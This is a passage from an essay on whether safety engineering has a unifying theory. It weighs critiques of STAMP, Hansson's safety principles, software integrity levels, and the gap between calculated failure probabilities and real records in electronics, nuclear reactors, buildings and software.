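In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) make this complaint about safety research in general, and STAMP is one of their main examples. They judge theories by a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A line of research makes progress if its new theories predict things the old ones didn't and some of those predictions come true. For instance, astronomers used Newton's laws to predict unknown planets and then found them.

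Rae and colleagues agree that STAMP was new and interesting when Leveson introduced it in 2004. But they write that it is "almost exactly the same theory" today, although many researchers have published applications of it. They also say nobody has found a case where its testable predictions differ from those of rivals such as the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which attributes accidents to ordinary variations in people's work that happen to combine badly. In their view, the theories of normal accidents and high reliability organisations have stagnated too.

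Experiments comparing systems methods with one another give some support to this criticism. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* compared STPA with EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. People using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods were only weakly to moderately consistent and accurate, with no significant differences between them. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared a STAMP-based method for investigating accidents with two alternatives and found no meaningful difference in how consistently the same person reached the same results. The same team concluded in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that researchers still had to demonstrate that such methods work.

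The best reply is probably that a theory used by engineers doesn't have to keep changing. The lower-bound theorem hasn't needed replacing either, and nobody considers that a flaw. Leveson's colleagues have also improved the method, though not the model. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) noted that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc, and he set out to give it a formal structure. With his procedure, an analyst checks each command against every combination of relevant conditions. For the "open" command, the conditions might be whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency, which makes eight cases.

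Unlike the older view of accidents, STAMP predicts that people who look for inadequate control will find dangers that people who look for failures miss. The missile defence study and, to a lesser extent, the car study support this. But FRAM's supporters would predict much the same thing, so these studies don't answer the point about FRAM. The comparison with the lower-bound theorem is also limited, because engineers can test the theorem by loading a steel beam until it collapses, and there is no equally direct test of STAMP.

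### A theory or a framework

STAMP does only moderately well on the derivation test. It explains many existing safeguards in the same terms: interlocks enforce constraints, inspections provide feedback, and incident reports correct managers' mistaken process models. But engineers can't derive the details of these safeguards from STAMP. Leveson writes that no tools exist for identifying hazards, which takes knowledge of the particular system. She also doubts there is a universal set of requirements for controlling safety, beyond a few that are "too general to be very useful".

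The mathematical theory of control, which engineers use to design thermostats and autopilots, is far more exact than STPA. Suppose feedback is delayed because a shower has a long pipe. The water stays cold, so you turn the tap further, and half a minute later it scalds you. An engineer can calculate how strongly a controller can react, for a given delay, before the temperature starts to swing out of control. With STPA, an analyst can notice that late feedback is dangerous but can't calculate how much delay is safe.

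Leveson's group simulates feedback and delay in organisations. One of her students, Matthieu Couturier, modelled the pressures that kept the painkiller Vioxx on the market. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone discovered its first severe side effects, so the feedback came too late to restrain sales. But nobody can measure a company's pressure on a regulator as precisely as the temperature of water, and the simulation's results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes.

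The results on prediction are mixed. Analysts have used STPA to find specific dangers before anyone was hurt, as the test requires. But STAMP may be too flexible as an explanation of past accidents. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. Most people would call this a part failure, but Dulac and colleagues write that the seals "did not adequately control the propellant gas release". If a leaking seal counts as inadequate control, it is hard to think of an accident that wouldn't, and so no accident could show that the theory was wrong.

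STAMP does better at influencing design, and best at applying to many fields. The missile defence analysts used their results to plan changes to the system. A report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, suggests that the agency could use STPA to simplify its guidance on digital controls, although this is weaker evidence than an actual change to a reactor would be. Leveson and her colleagues have applied the same ideas to spacecraft, drug regulation and a town's water supply.

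STAMP is therefore a framework, not a unifying theory. It is much more useful than the risk matrix, because engineers who work through the four kinds of unsafe control action can find dangers they hadn't thought of. But they will find the danger of the sliding train only if one of them knows that wheels can lock on icy rails.

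## The case that safety engineering is a collection of methods

Engineers who use theories of probability, plasticity, proof and control still have to supply much of the knowledge themselves, such as the fact that wheels can lock on icy rails. People who hold the toolkit view think this knowledge makes up most of the field and that the theories are only some of its tools. The field's origins fit their view. David Smith writes in the opening chapter of his textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* that safety and reliability engineering "did not develop as a unified discipline". It grew out of activities that used to belong to separate branches of engineering.

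But a field can begin as separate subjects and be unified later. Physicists treated electricity and magnetism separately until James Clerk Maxwell described both with one set of equations in the 1860s. Anyone who sees safety engineering as a toolkit therefore needs a reason to expect its methods to stay separate. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers one in *Safe Design* (2006), arguing that many of these methods guard against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

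### Twenty-four principles in four groups

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature of safety engineering and sorted them into four groups.

*Inherently safe design* means removing a danger instead of containing it, for example by building with fireproof materials rather than keeping flammable ones cool. *Safety reserves* are margins beyond what engineers expect to need, such as the extra strength of a beam or the minimum distance between two aircraft. *Safe failure* means that a device ends up in a harmless state when it breaks or its operator loses control. A train with a dead man's handle stops if the driver falls asleep and lets go. *Procedural safeguards* are things that people do, such as training operators, maintaining equipment and reporting incidents.

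An engineer can use these groups to check a design for omissions, but can't derive one principle from another. Understanding why a beam needs spare strength doesn't help anyone invent the dead man's handle. Hansson wrote in 2006 that he knew of no "fully general account of principles for safe design", although engineers had described safe design in many particular fields.

### Dangers without probabilities

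Hansson thinks these methods are meant to do much more than reduce the probability of harm. If that were all they did, probability theory could still unify them. Engineers would calculate how much each method reduced the probability and choose the cheapest combination.

He relies on decision theory's distinction between *risk*, when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in roulette, and *uncertainty*, when they don't know the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. Engineers who design something new face both. A carmaker may know from experience how often a brake part breaks. But some drivers given better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and nobody could have meaningfully estimated the probability of that reaction before the cars were on the road.

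Safety factors show how the two mix. According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, which Hansson summarises, a safety factor protects against five things:

- loads higher than expected
- materials worse than expected
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design.

Engineers can describe the first two with probability distributions, although they seldom have enough data on extreme cases, such as the very weak steel in the National Bureau of Standards' calculations. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong.

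Hansson illustrates this with an imaginary ship. A shipbuilder produces a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The money could save far more people elsewhere, so the analysts recommend leaving the lifeboats out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, and an error could lead to disaster.

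A defender of probability can reply that analysts should include the chance of being wrong. Suppose they calculate that the ship will sink on 1 voyage in a billion, but there is 1 chance in 1,000 that they have made a serious mistake and the true figure is 1 voyage in 10,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times what they first calculated. The cost of saving a life falls from $1 billion to about $10 million, and the lifeboats may well be worth buying. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) writes more generally that a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle be able to deal with all the uncertainties in a structure. He also acknowledges that in practice engineers still use other concepts, such as robustness and quality assurance.

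This reply shows that probability theory can make sense of lifeboats on an unsinkable ship. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, a figure that no test of the ship could provide. If the analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead, each life saved would cost about $500 million. Engineers could try to estimate the figure from how often similar calculations have been badly wrong, but there are few such records for new designs, where mistakes are most likely.

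In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) offer a way to reconcile the two sides by treating safety factor rules as methods for making decisions rather than standards of what makes a decision right. A driver who stays two seconds behind the car in front is following a rule of this kind. It is easy to apply and usually works, even though the safe distance depends on the brakes and the road. On this reading, probability theory could still explain which decisions are right, while safety factors give engineers a quick way to reach them.

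The theory, however, would have to show which safety factor is right to unify the methods. Ellingwood's team largely did this for snow and the weight of a roof, but nobody has done it for unknown kinds of failure. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, therefore treat probabilistic design and safety factors as complementary. They recommend probabilistic analysis for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, and safety factors for dangers without meaningful probabilities. That seems about right for most one-off designs.

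### How IEC 61508 turns a target into a list

Software engineers face the same difficulty in a more extreme form and have dealt with it in their standards. Under IEC 61508, the main standard for industrial control equipment, engineers identify hazards and work out how much each safety function has to reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the function's *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, which sets a target for how often the function may fail.

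| Level | Function in continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Function needed only occasionally: failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Suppose an emergency valve has to close when a tank overheats, and the plant can accept a failure on slightly fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. The function that closes the valve then needs safety integrity level 3. Engineers can use industry records of how often such valves stick, but they have no comparable records for new software, so they would have to test it.

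If a program fails at an average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need to run it for about 46,000 hours, just over five years, without a failure. To show that it meets the weakest target for level 4 in continuous use, one failure in 100 million hours, they would need about 53,000 years. In *Issues in Safety Assurance*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2003) told a conference that even heroic testing is unlikely to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours. Even level 1 requires a rate ten times lower in continuous use.

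IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, recommends techniques. In a 1997 version, the software part has tables of methods such as modelling, performance testing and static analysis, which means checking a program's text without running it. The recommendations get stronger as the safety integrity level rises. In the 2010 edition, all of Part 7 is an overview of techniques, with separate annexes for random hardware failures, design mistakes and software.

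Most of the lists allow exceptions. The equipment maker Omron explains in *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* that, under several tables in the hardware part, a company can leave out even a "highly recommended" technique if it records its reasons. This flexibility makes sense for a toolkit, since nobody can derive from a theory which combination of techniques is enough.

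Aviation's standard, DO-178C, works in a similar way but with a weaker guarantee. A piece of software's level depends on how bad the consequences of its failure would be, and higher levels add more objectives, such as reviewing requirements or testing a certain share of the code. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) point out in *Software safety: relating software assurance and software integrity* that the previous edition, DO-178B, contained an explicit warning against treating a level as a failure rate.

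Committees choose the techniques on such lists by consensus, which can take a long time. In *Collected stopgap measures*, posted to a system-safety mailing list, a committee member describes trying to get proof-based methods into IEC 61508. In 2010 most members of a German working group opposed the idea, and one was convinced that Hoare's logic could not work. The group agreed on a proposal in 2016 and sent it to the IEC in 2018, almost fifty years after Hoare's paper was published.

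### The evidence for the levels

The targets would be useful if engineers who followed the recommendations for level 3 produced software that failed less often than level 2 software. McDermid (2001) looked for evidence of this and, according to Habli and colleagues, concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. They also quote Felix Redmill, who wrote that the choice of processes for each level rested on "value judgements".

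The most direct evidence comes from German and Mooney's study of aircraft software, which Martyn Thomas reported. They used static analysis on programs written to levels A and B of DO-178B, the two strictest. They found one defect in every 6 to 60 lines of C and one in every 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed to make proofs easier. About 1% of the defects had implications for safety. They found no significant difference between levels A and B.

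Because both levels are strict, the study doesn't show whether either is better than the lower levels. The choice of language seems to have made more difference than the level, although different companies may also have written the programs for different purposes. Thomas concluded that engineers should abandon integrity levels. He argued that the levels set impossible targets, so developers concentrate on satisfying the standard instead of on making the system safe. He also pointed to projects in which better methods had reduced defects and costs, and saw no reason to reserve them for the highest levels.

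Graydon and Holloway, in the NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, agree with defenders of the standards that aviation software has an excellent safety record, but not that the standards must be the reason. Careful developers might both follow a standard and write safe programs, even if the standard made no difference. Several people at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software even if nobody made them follow a standard. A standard could still help by keeping less competent companies out, or by giving inspectors a reason to demand changes, but nobody had measured these effects either.

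Graydon and Holloway also note that DO-178C is mostly about correctness. Following it helps to show that a program meets its requirements, but those requirements come from a separate safety analysis. A team could therefore meet every objective in the standard and still deliver software that is unsafe because its requirements were wrong, as with the braking logic of the Airbus at Warsaw.

This lack of evidence helps explain why specialists disagree so much about software safety. Ladkin (2005) describes a study of faults that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults at least as rare as the 5,000-year errors that Hoare wrote about. Specialists largely agree that testing can't be expected to find such faults, but he writes that they disagree about what a developer may then claim about the program's safety. If two companies use different techniques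 and neither has an accident in ten years, their records can't show which was right.

In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (1998), Fenton and Neil complained that many standards recommended or required technologies that nobody had shown to be effective. EEJournal reported a similar criticism in 2017 from a speaker at a meeting of safety specialists, who called most standards an "unverified hypothesis".

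The standards support the toolkit view because they look like collections of separate methods, and nobody has derived them from a theory. But they also pose a problem for that view, because a good toolkit contains methods that people have justified one by one, and many of the methods in these standards rest on experts' agreement that they ought to help.

### Whether there is a science of safety

Researchers who study how organisations manage safety have a similar argument about their own subject. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel questioned whether safety can be studied scientifically, since people usually define it as the absence of accidents. Terje Aven's *What is safety science?* defends the idea of a safety science but argues that it needs a broader view of uncertainty. In *Addressing the foundations of safety science*, Jean-Christophe Le Coze and colleagues write that there is "no unitary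 standard" for safety research, and that researchers' philosophical assumptions influence what they count as safe. Dekker's *The Science of Safety* (2019) reviews the main theories of each decade since the 1900s and concludes that safety is a social science, though with a preliminary and flawed basis.

According to Cooper's *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*, many people in the field take the more practical view that safety science is a store of knowledge from other sciences that they can use to prevent harm. This is close to the toolkit view, and it has the advantage that people can judge the knowledge by whether it works.

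Rae and colleagues, who criticised STAMP for not progressing, think that nobody is checking. They diagnose the whole subject with more of Lakatos's account of science, in which a research programme has a *hard core* of central ideas that researchers protect and other assumptions that they are willing to change. Newton's followers treated his laws of motion as the core, but they could change their assumption about which planets existed by supposing there was another one. That failed for Mercury, whose orbit nobody could explain until Einstein replaced the core. A programme becomes *degenerate* when researchers keep changing the assumptions to explain failures and no longer predict anything new that turns out to be true.

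One of their examples is *safety climate*, which roughly means workers' shared impression of how seriously their employer takes safety. Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980, along with new predictions about accidents. Researchers then produced many questionnaires for measuring it, and consultants sold programmes for improving it. But almost thirty years passed before a few researchers seriously questioned whether the questionnaires measured something different from job satisfaction, or whether averaging workers' answers measures a property of the whole company. Researchers who study organisations in general had been discussing these problems long before.

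Another method, the *safety case*, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A railway company might argue that a lock keeps its train doors from opening in motion, and attach the analysis and tests of the lock. Industry was already using safety cases widely when the journal *Safety Science* first mentioned them in 1996. Researchers soon developed procedures for reviewing the arguments and a notation for drawing them. Twenty years later, some of the same researchers wrote that somebody still needed to study whether safety cases were effective. By then regulators in aviation, rail, oil and nuclear power were relying on them or something equivalent.

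Rae and colleagues call safety science the place "where research programs come to die". They describe a recurring pattern in which safety researchers borrow an idea from another field, companies adopt it before anyone has tested it, and researchers then publish variations on it.

People who see safety science as a store of useful knowledge could reply that Lakatos's test is unfair to them because they never claimed to have a hard core. A first-aid manual doesn't have to predict anything new either. But someone does have to test whether its advice works. Rae and colleagues found very few studies that test safety advice in this way, and most of those were poor.

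Cooper attempted a rough check using British accident statistics. Between 1986 and 2018, reports of less serious injuries fell by about two-thirds, while deaths and serious injuries stayed at about 24,000 a year. He thinks safety culture, an idea companies took up around 1990, contributed to the fall. The evidence is weak because the injury-reporting rules changed twice and he used totals rather than rates. It is also hard to say what the companies adopted, since researchers have published more than 50 definitions of safety culture.

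This criticism applies much less to structural engineering. Rae and colleagues deliberately leave the stability of airframes and the correctness of programs to the engineers who design them, and study practices that any organisation could use. They also say that the few research programmes in safety science that are making progress usually concern specific technologies or biological processes. Their criticism is good evidence against a general theory of managing safety, but it does not rule out successful theories of particular machines and materials.

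### A modest unity

A middle position is that safety engineers share a few principles, even if they have no theory to derive them from. Hansson says engineers in many fields use inherently safe design, safety factors, automatic shutdown and independent barriers, and that these cover a large part of safe design. Engineers use the same ideas in reactors, trains and ships, so the ideas do well on the test of reach. The *Handbook of Safety Principles* has separate chapters on barriers, safety margins, inherently safe design, maintenance and many other topics, which engineers from any industry could use.

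These principles would be more than a checklist if engineers could use them to choose between conflicting designs, and sometimes they can. For example, the preference for removing a danger over containing it is enough for an engineer to choose a harmless solvent over a poisonous one stored in a strong tank.

The choice is harder when every option is dangerous in some way. Early household refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if it leaked. Manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which neither burn nor poison anyone in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer. Many refrigerators now use isobutane, which spares the ozone layer but is flammable. An engineer who only knows that removing the danger is best can't tell which of these gases to use. The choice depends on atmospheric chemistry and on how much isobutane can leak into a kitchen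 without a serious risk of fire.

Principles can also conflict with each other. The Titanic had watertight compartments but lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and Hansson draws the lesson that better early barriers are no excuse for weaker later ones. In July 1915 the owners of the Eastland, a Great Lakes passenger ship already known to be unstable, added lifeboats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later it rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The extra boats strengthened the last barrier but made the ship less stable. A naval architect could have settled the conflict by calculating how far the loaded ship could lean and still right itself. That calculation comes from the theory of floating bodies, which doesn't apply to safety problems such as choosing a gas for a refrigerator.

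## Whether calculated failure probabilities match the record

Hansson argues that engineers can't assign meaningful probabilities to many dangers. One way to test this is to compare calculated probabilities with what happened afterwards. If probability is the core of safety engineering, the two should roughly agree. A mismatch would mean that engineers can't use the mathematics to find out how safe a particular machine or building is, though it wouldn't refute the mathematics itself.

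### The electronics handbook

Electronics offers the most comparisons, because engineers can count the failures of thousands of similar devices. For decades many American military contracts required suppliers to predict reliability with MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook that dates from 1961. To predict how often a transistor will fail, an engineer looks up its base failure rate, λb, and multiplies it by a series of factors:

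λ = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

The factors stand for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and surroundings. The handbook's figures come from curves fitted to records of past failures. In an invented example, a part has a base rate of 0.02 failures per million hours, and its factors multiply to 30, so its predicted rate is 0.6 per million hours. A radio that needs 1,000 such parts should fail 600 times per million hours, or about once every 1,700 hours. Adding the rates is another form of Lusser's law.

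Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to a report by the US National Research Council, collected comparisons between such predictions and later experience. These are some of them:

| Equipment | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours between failures | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio selector | 12,400 | 6,706 | 0.54 |
| Office workstation | 7,800 | 92,000 | 11.8 |
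| Army radio from maker D | 2,000 | 624 | 0.31 |
| Army radio from maker E | 2,000 | 51 | 0.03 |
| Army radio from maker F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 3.0 |

Engineers could not correct the predictions by dividing them all by the same number, because some were too high, others were too low, and the size of the error varied. Makers D and E predicted the same figure, but D's radio lasted twelve times as long between failures as E's. In a US Army survey of defence systems, the predicted time between failures ranged from 1.2 to 218 times the time achieved.

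The predictions were also poor at showing which product was better. Nine makers competed to supply the Army radio, and the radios with higher predictions tended to do somewhat better, but with only nine radios this could easily be chance. The Army survey, which covered many kinds of equipment, found that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

Peter and his co-authors give several reasons for these errors. The handbook covers the failures of parts, but in two surveys from the 1990s, parts caused only 16% and 22% of electronic system failures. Design, manufacturing and software caused many of the rest. The records behind the handbook also went out of date quickly. When engineers extended the formula from one edition to a new memory chip, the formula predicted a failure every 13 seconds.

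The handbook also assumed that a part's failure rate stays constant throughout its life. Tests in the early 1960s suggested that the rate fell with time, but supporters of the handbook dismissed these results as anomalies. Some of its successors allowed for an early period of falling failure rates, called infant mortality. One eventually extended this period to 100,000 hours, more than eleven years of continuous use.

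Some of the factors were close to guesswork. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2018) describes a comparison with an airborne radar in which the quality factor could be anything from 0.25 to 10. No standard procedure existed for choosing the value, so an analyst's choice could change the answer fortyfold.

### From one formula to many mechanisms

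The critics want engineers to use *physics of failure* instead, which means working out how each kind of damage happens. For example, a solder joint holds a chip to a circuit board. The chip and the board expand by different amounts when they warm up, so the joint flexes every time somebody switches the device on or off, and it eventually cracks. Engineers can estimate how many cycles the joint will survive from its shape, its material and the change in temperature. The handbook's formula uses only a steady temperature, so it doesn't account for the difference between a radio that runs all day and one that soldiers switch on and off every hour.

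Heat affects each mechanism differently. The speed of a chemical process depends on its *activation energy*, the energy it needs to get going. Pandian and colleagues list values of about 0.3 electronvolts for the breakdown of the thin insulating layer in a transistor and 1 electronvolt or more for the migration of metal in a chip's wiring. By the standard formula, warming a chip from 25°C to 70°C would speed up the first process about fivefold and the second at least 160-fold, so a single temperature factor can't be right for both.

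A National Research Council panel agreed with the critics. Fries, Cherry and colleagues write in *Summary of Findings and Recommendations From the National Research Council Report* that the handbook and its successors have "grave deficiencies", and they recommend physics of failure. The critics are not fully independent of one another, because Michael Pecht, who has long worked on physics of failure, sat on the panel and helped write both critiques. But the comparisons come from many separate studies, and the US Army no longer allows the handbook in its requests for bids.

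Many engineers kept using it anyway. In a 2008 survey by a US Navy centre, 80% of respondents still did, and Pandian and colleagues reported ten years later that the aviation electronics industry was still using it. It is quick and requires little knowledge of how the equipment works, whereas physics of failure requires a good deal, including knowledge of how customers will treat the product. Peter and his co-authors acknowledge that it can also be hard to combine the results for separate mechanisms into a prediction for a whole system.

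This history counts against the idea that probability unified reliability engineering in practice. Engineers had a general formula but found that they could predict better with local theories for solder, wiring and so on. Most of the predictive power comes from physics and chemistry, though engineers still need the mathematics of coherent systems to combine the results, and that mathematics never required constant failure rates.

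### Core melts in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers had a harder problem because the accident they most feared had never happened in the kind of plant they were studying. An attempt in the 1960s to estimate its probability had produced figures between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per reactor per year, which the regulator's staff considered useless. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, in March 1972 Norman Rasmussen of MIT proposed calculating the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and adding them up.

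The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years. It combined event trees with fault trees. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Analysts then use fault trees to calculate the probability that each system fails, based on records of faulty pumps and valves and estimates of human error.

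Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 *reactor-years* (one reactor running for one year) and that emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 when needed. This path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of paths and combined the probabilities of those that ended in a core melt, for a total of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

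At the time, American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record was little help in checking the calculated probability, because even if the true rate had been 1 in 200 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no melts would have been more than one in three. Reactors have now run long enough for a rough comparison, although the result depends on what we count. The reactor-year figures below are approximate.

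| What we count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled power reactors in the US | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Power reactors worldwide, counting accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| Power reactors worldwide, counting melted cores | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |

The American accident is Three Mile Island in 1979. The worldwide rows also include Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted after one tsunami. They exclude partial melting in some early designs, such as the Fermi reactor, which was cooled with liquid sodium.

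The first row is the fairest test, since the study covered only American water-cooled reactors. If the study's figure was right, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years was about 22%, so Three Mile Island doesn't show that the figure was wrong. The worldwide record suggests that the true rate is several times higher, but that record includes Chernobyl, whose reactor had a very different design. An error of three to five times would be quite good for a calculation about an accident that nobody had seen.

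George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who advised the nuclear regulator, recalls that experts had thought a core melt was extremely unlikely and would be catastrophic. Rasmussen's team calculated that a melt was much more likely, but that the typical one would probably kill nobody outside the plant. Four years after the study, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island, and very little radioactivity escaped. One accident is not much evidence, but a good theory should make surprising predictions like this.

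But the team was too confident in its numbers. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the summary presented very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified. The commission set up an outside review in 1977, and the reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties.

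In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that risk analysts assume plants have no design problems, suffer no damage from ageing and always meet safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. Apostolakis answers part of this criticism by citing a study in which the regulator found that only 1% of the violations of plants' design requirements in 1998 had any safety significance. However, one significant violation may be enough for a serious accident.

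### Buildings and bridges

Structural engineers have often refused to compare calculated failure probabilities with the record of collapses. The National Bureau of Standards called its failure probabilities notional, and *Correction of collapse probability of bridges* notes that writers in the field deny any connection between calculated probabilities and observed collapses. If engineers say in advance that their probabilities don't refer to real collapses, they can't claim the low number of collapses as a success for the theory.

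In a 2017 article on bridges, the Swiss-based engineer Dirk Proske reported "good agreement" between the observed rate of collapse and the failure probability that modern codes aim for. Proske and Schmid (2022) made the same comparison for buildings in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, using 21 publications that calculate failure probabilities. With earthquakes and floods excluded, the median calculated probability was about 11 in a million per year, while about 3 buildings in a million collapse each year worldwide. The calculated figure is about three times too high. They write that the difference for bridges and dams is usually about a factor of two.

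The calculations and the records measure different things, so their agreement is weaker support for probability than it looks. A calculated failure means that one part of a structure exceeds one limit, which may not bring the building down, while an observed collapse means that all or much of the building fell, for any reason. The individual results also varied from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion per year, so the agreement between the middle values could be partly luck.

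Human error is a more serious difficulty, because the safety calculations behind building codes generally exclude it. In a 1976 study of about 800 cases of damage to structures, the Swiss engineers Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider attributed about three-quarters of the cases to human error. If the same share applies to collapses, fewer than 1 building in a million collapses each year from the causes that the calculations cover. The calculated probability would then be about thirteen times too high, rather than three times.

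Calculations may therefore come close to the record because two omissions partly cancel out. Engineers leave out mistakes, which makes their figures too low, and much of a building's spare strength, which makes the figures too high. If so, the match is weak evidence that engineers understand why buildings collapse, and it might not continue in a country where builders make more mistakes. Proske and Schmid found worryingly high collapse rates in several developing countries, which other researchers often attribute to human error and lack of training.

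Engineers can try to include human error in the calculation, and three of the publications that Proske and Schmid collected did so for different buildings and stages of construction. The resulting failure probabilities ranged from about 6 in a million to 9 in 100 per year. Nobody has good enough data to say which figure is realistic for a given building site, so checking the drawings and the work is probably more useful than calculating how often people will make mistakes.

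### Software that nobody can test for long enough

For the most critical software, engineers have no failure record to compare with the calculated probabilities. Aviation authorities want a failure that could destroy an aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't show that a program meets such a target.

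Their reasoning uses the formula for a program's chance of running t hours without failing, e^(−λt), which also gave the 53,000 years of testing for the strictest level of IEC 61508. For testers to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, a program that failed exactly that often would have to have only a 5% chance of passing the test:

e^(−t/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 billion hours

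Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Ten thousand computers running the program day and night would need 34 years, and the test would show only how the program behaves with the inputs the testers chose. If the program failed once, the programmers would fix the fault and have a new program to test.

Some statisticians had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, such as the one by Jelinski and Moranda, which extrapolate from the rate at which testers find faults. Butler and Finelli conclude that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing. A model may fit the common faults well, but meeting the target depends on the rare ones that testers haven't found.

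Specialists have largely accepted this limit. Littlewood, who built some of the best-known models himself, writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Standards have been slower to reflect it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest level, while another part states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

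A successful program may eventually run for hundreds of millions of hours on a large fleet of aircraft, but by the time airlines have this evidence, passengers have already taken the risk. The argument shows only that nobody can give a well-supported number for how safe critical software is, not that the software is unsafe. Developers therefore have to rely on other kinds of evidence, such as proofs and reviews.

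### Whether wrong totals can still be useful

The best-known defence of these calculations is Apostolakis's *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He argues that critics pay too much attention to the total failure probability. In his view, analysts calculate probabilities mainly to find out how a system can fail and which dangers matter most, so the results can be valuable even if the total is badly wrong.

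His clearest example is an incinerator for chemical weapons at Tooele, Utah. Analysts studied the plant during construction and found that the greatest danger to workers was that vapour from the weapons could build up and ignite in an airlock leading to a furnace. The designers added a vent to the airlock, and the operators limited how long anything could stay inside it. One could see that these changes were sensible without knowing the exact probability of an explosion.

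In another case, engineers had examined the power units that worked the space shuttle's controls and listed 313 ways an accident could happen. They marked 106 as critical. Later analysts calculated the probabilities and found that 20 of the 313 accounted for 99% of the risk of losing the shuttle or its crew. Two of those 20 had not been marked critical. NASA could have used this result to focus on a much shorter list.

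But ranking also depends on the numbers. Suppose analysts put one danger at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The first is still larger if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, but the order may be reversed if each could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Errors that affect every estimate equally don't change a ranking, but the errors in MIL-HDBK-217 were unequal, so it was a poor guide to which equipment was better.

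*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes exercises in which several teams received the same information about a plant and calculated the probability of the same accident, such as a gas release that kills members of the public. Their answers commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by as much as a million. At most one of two such answers can be close to the truth, so the paper rejects the claim that calculated probabilities are accurate enough to show whether a plant meets a safety target.

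They are more sympathetic to Apostolakis's claim that the work is useful, and think a well-done analysis probably helps people design safer systems. But nobody has tested whether it helps more than the same effort without the numbers. At Tooele, the analysts might have noticed the airlock with STPA, or simply by asking what could collect in it.

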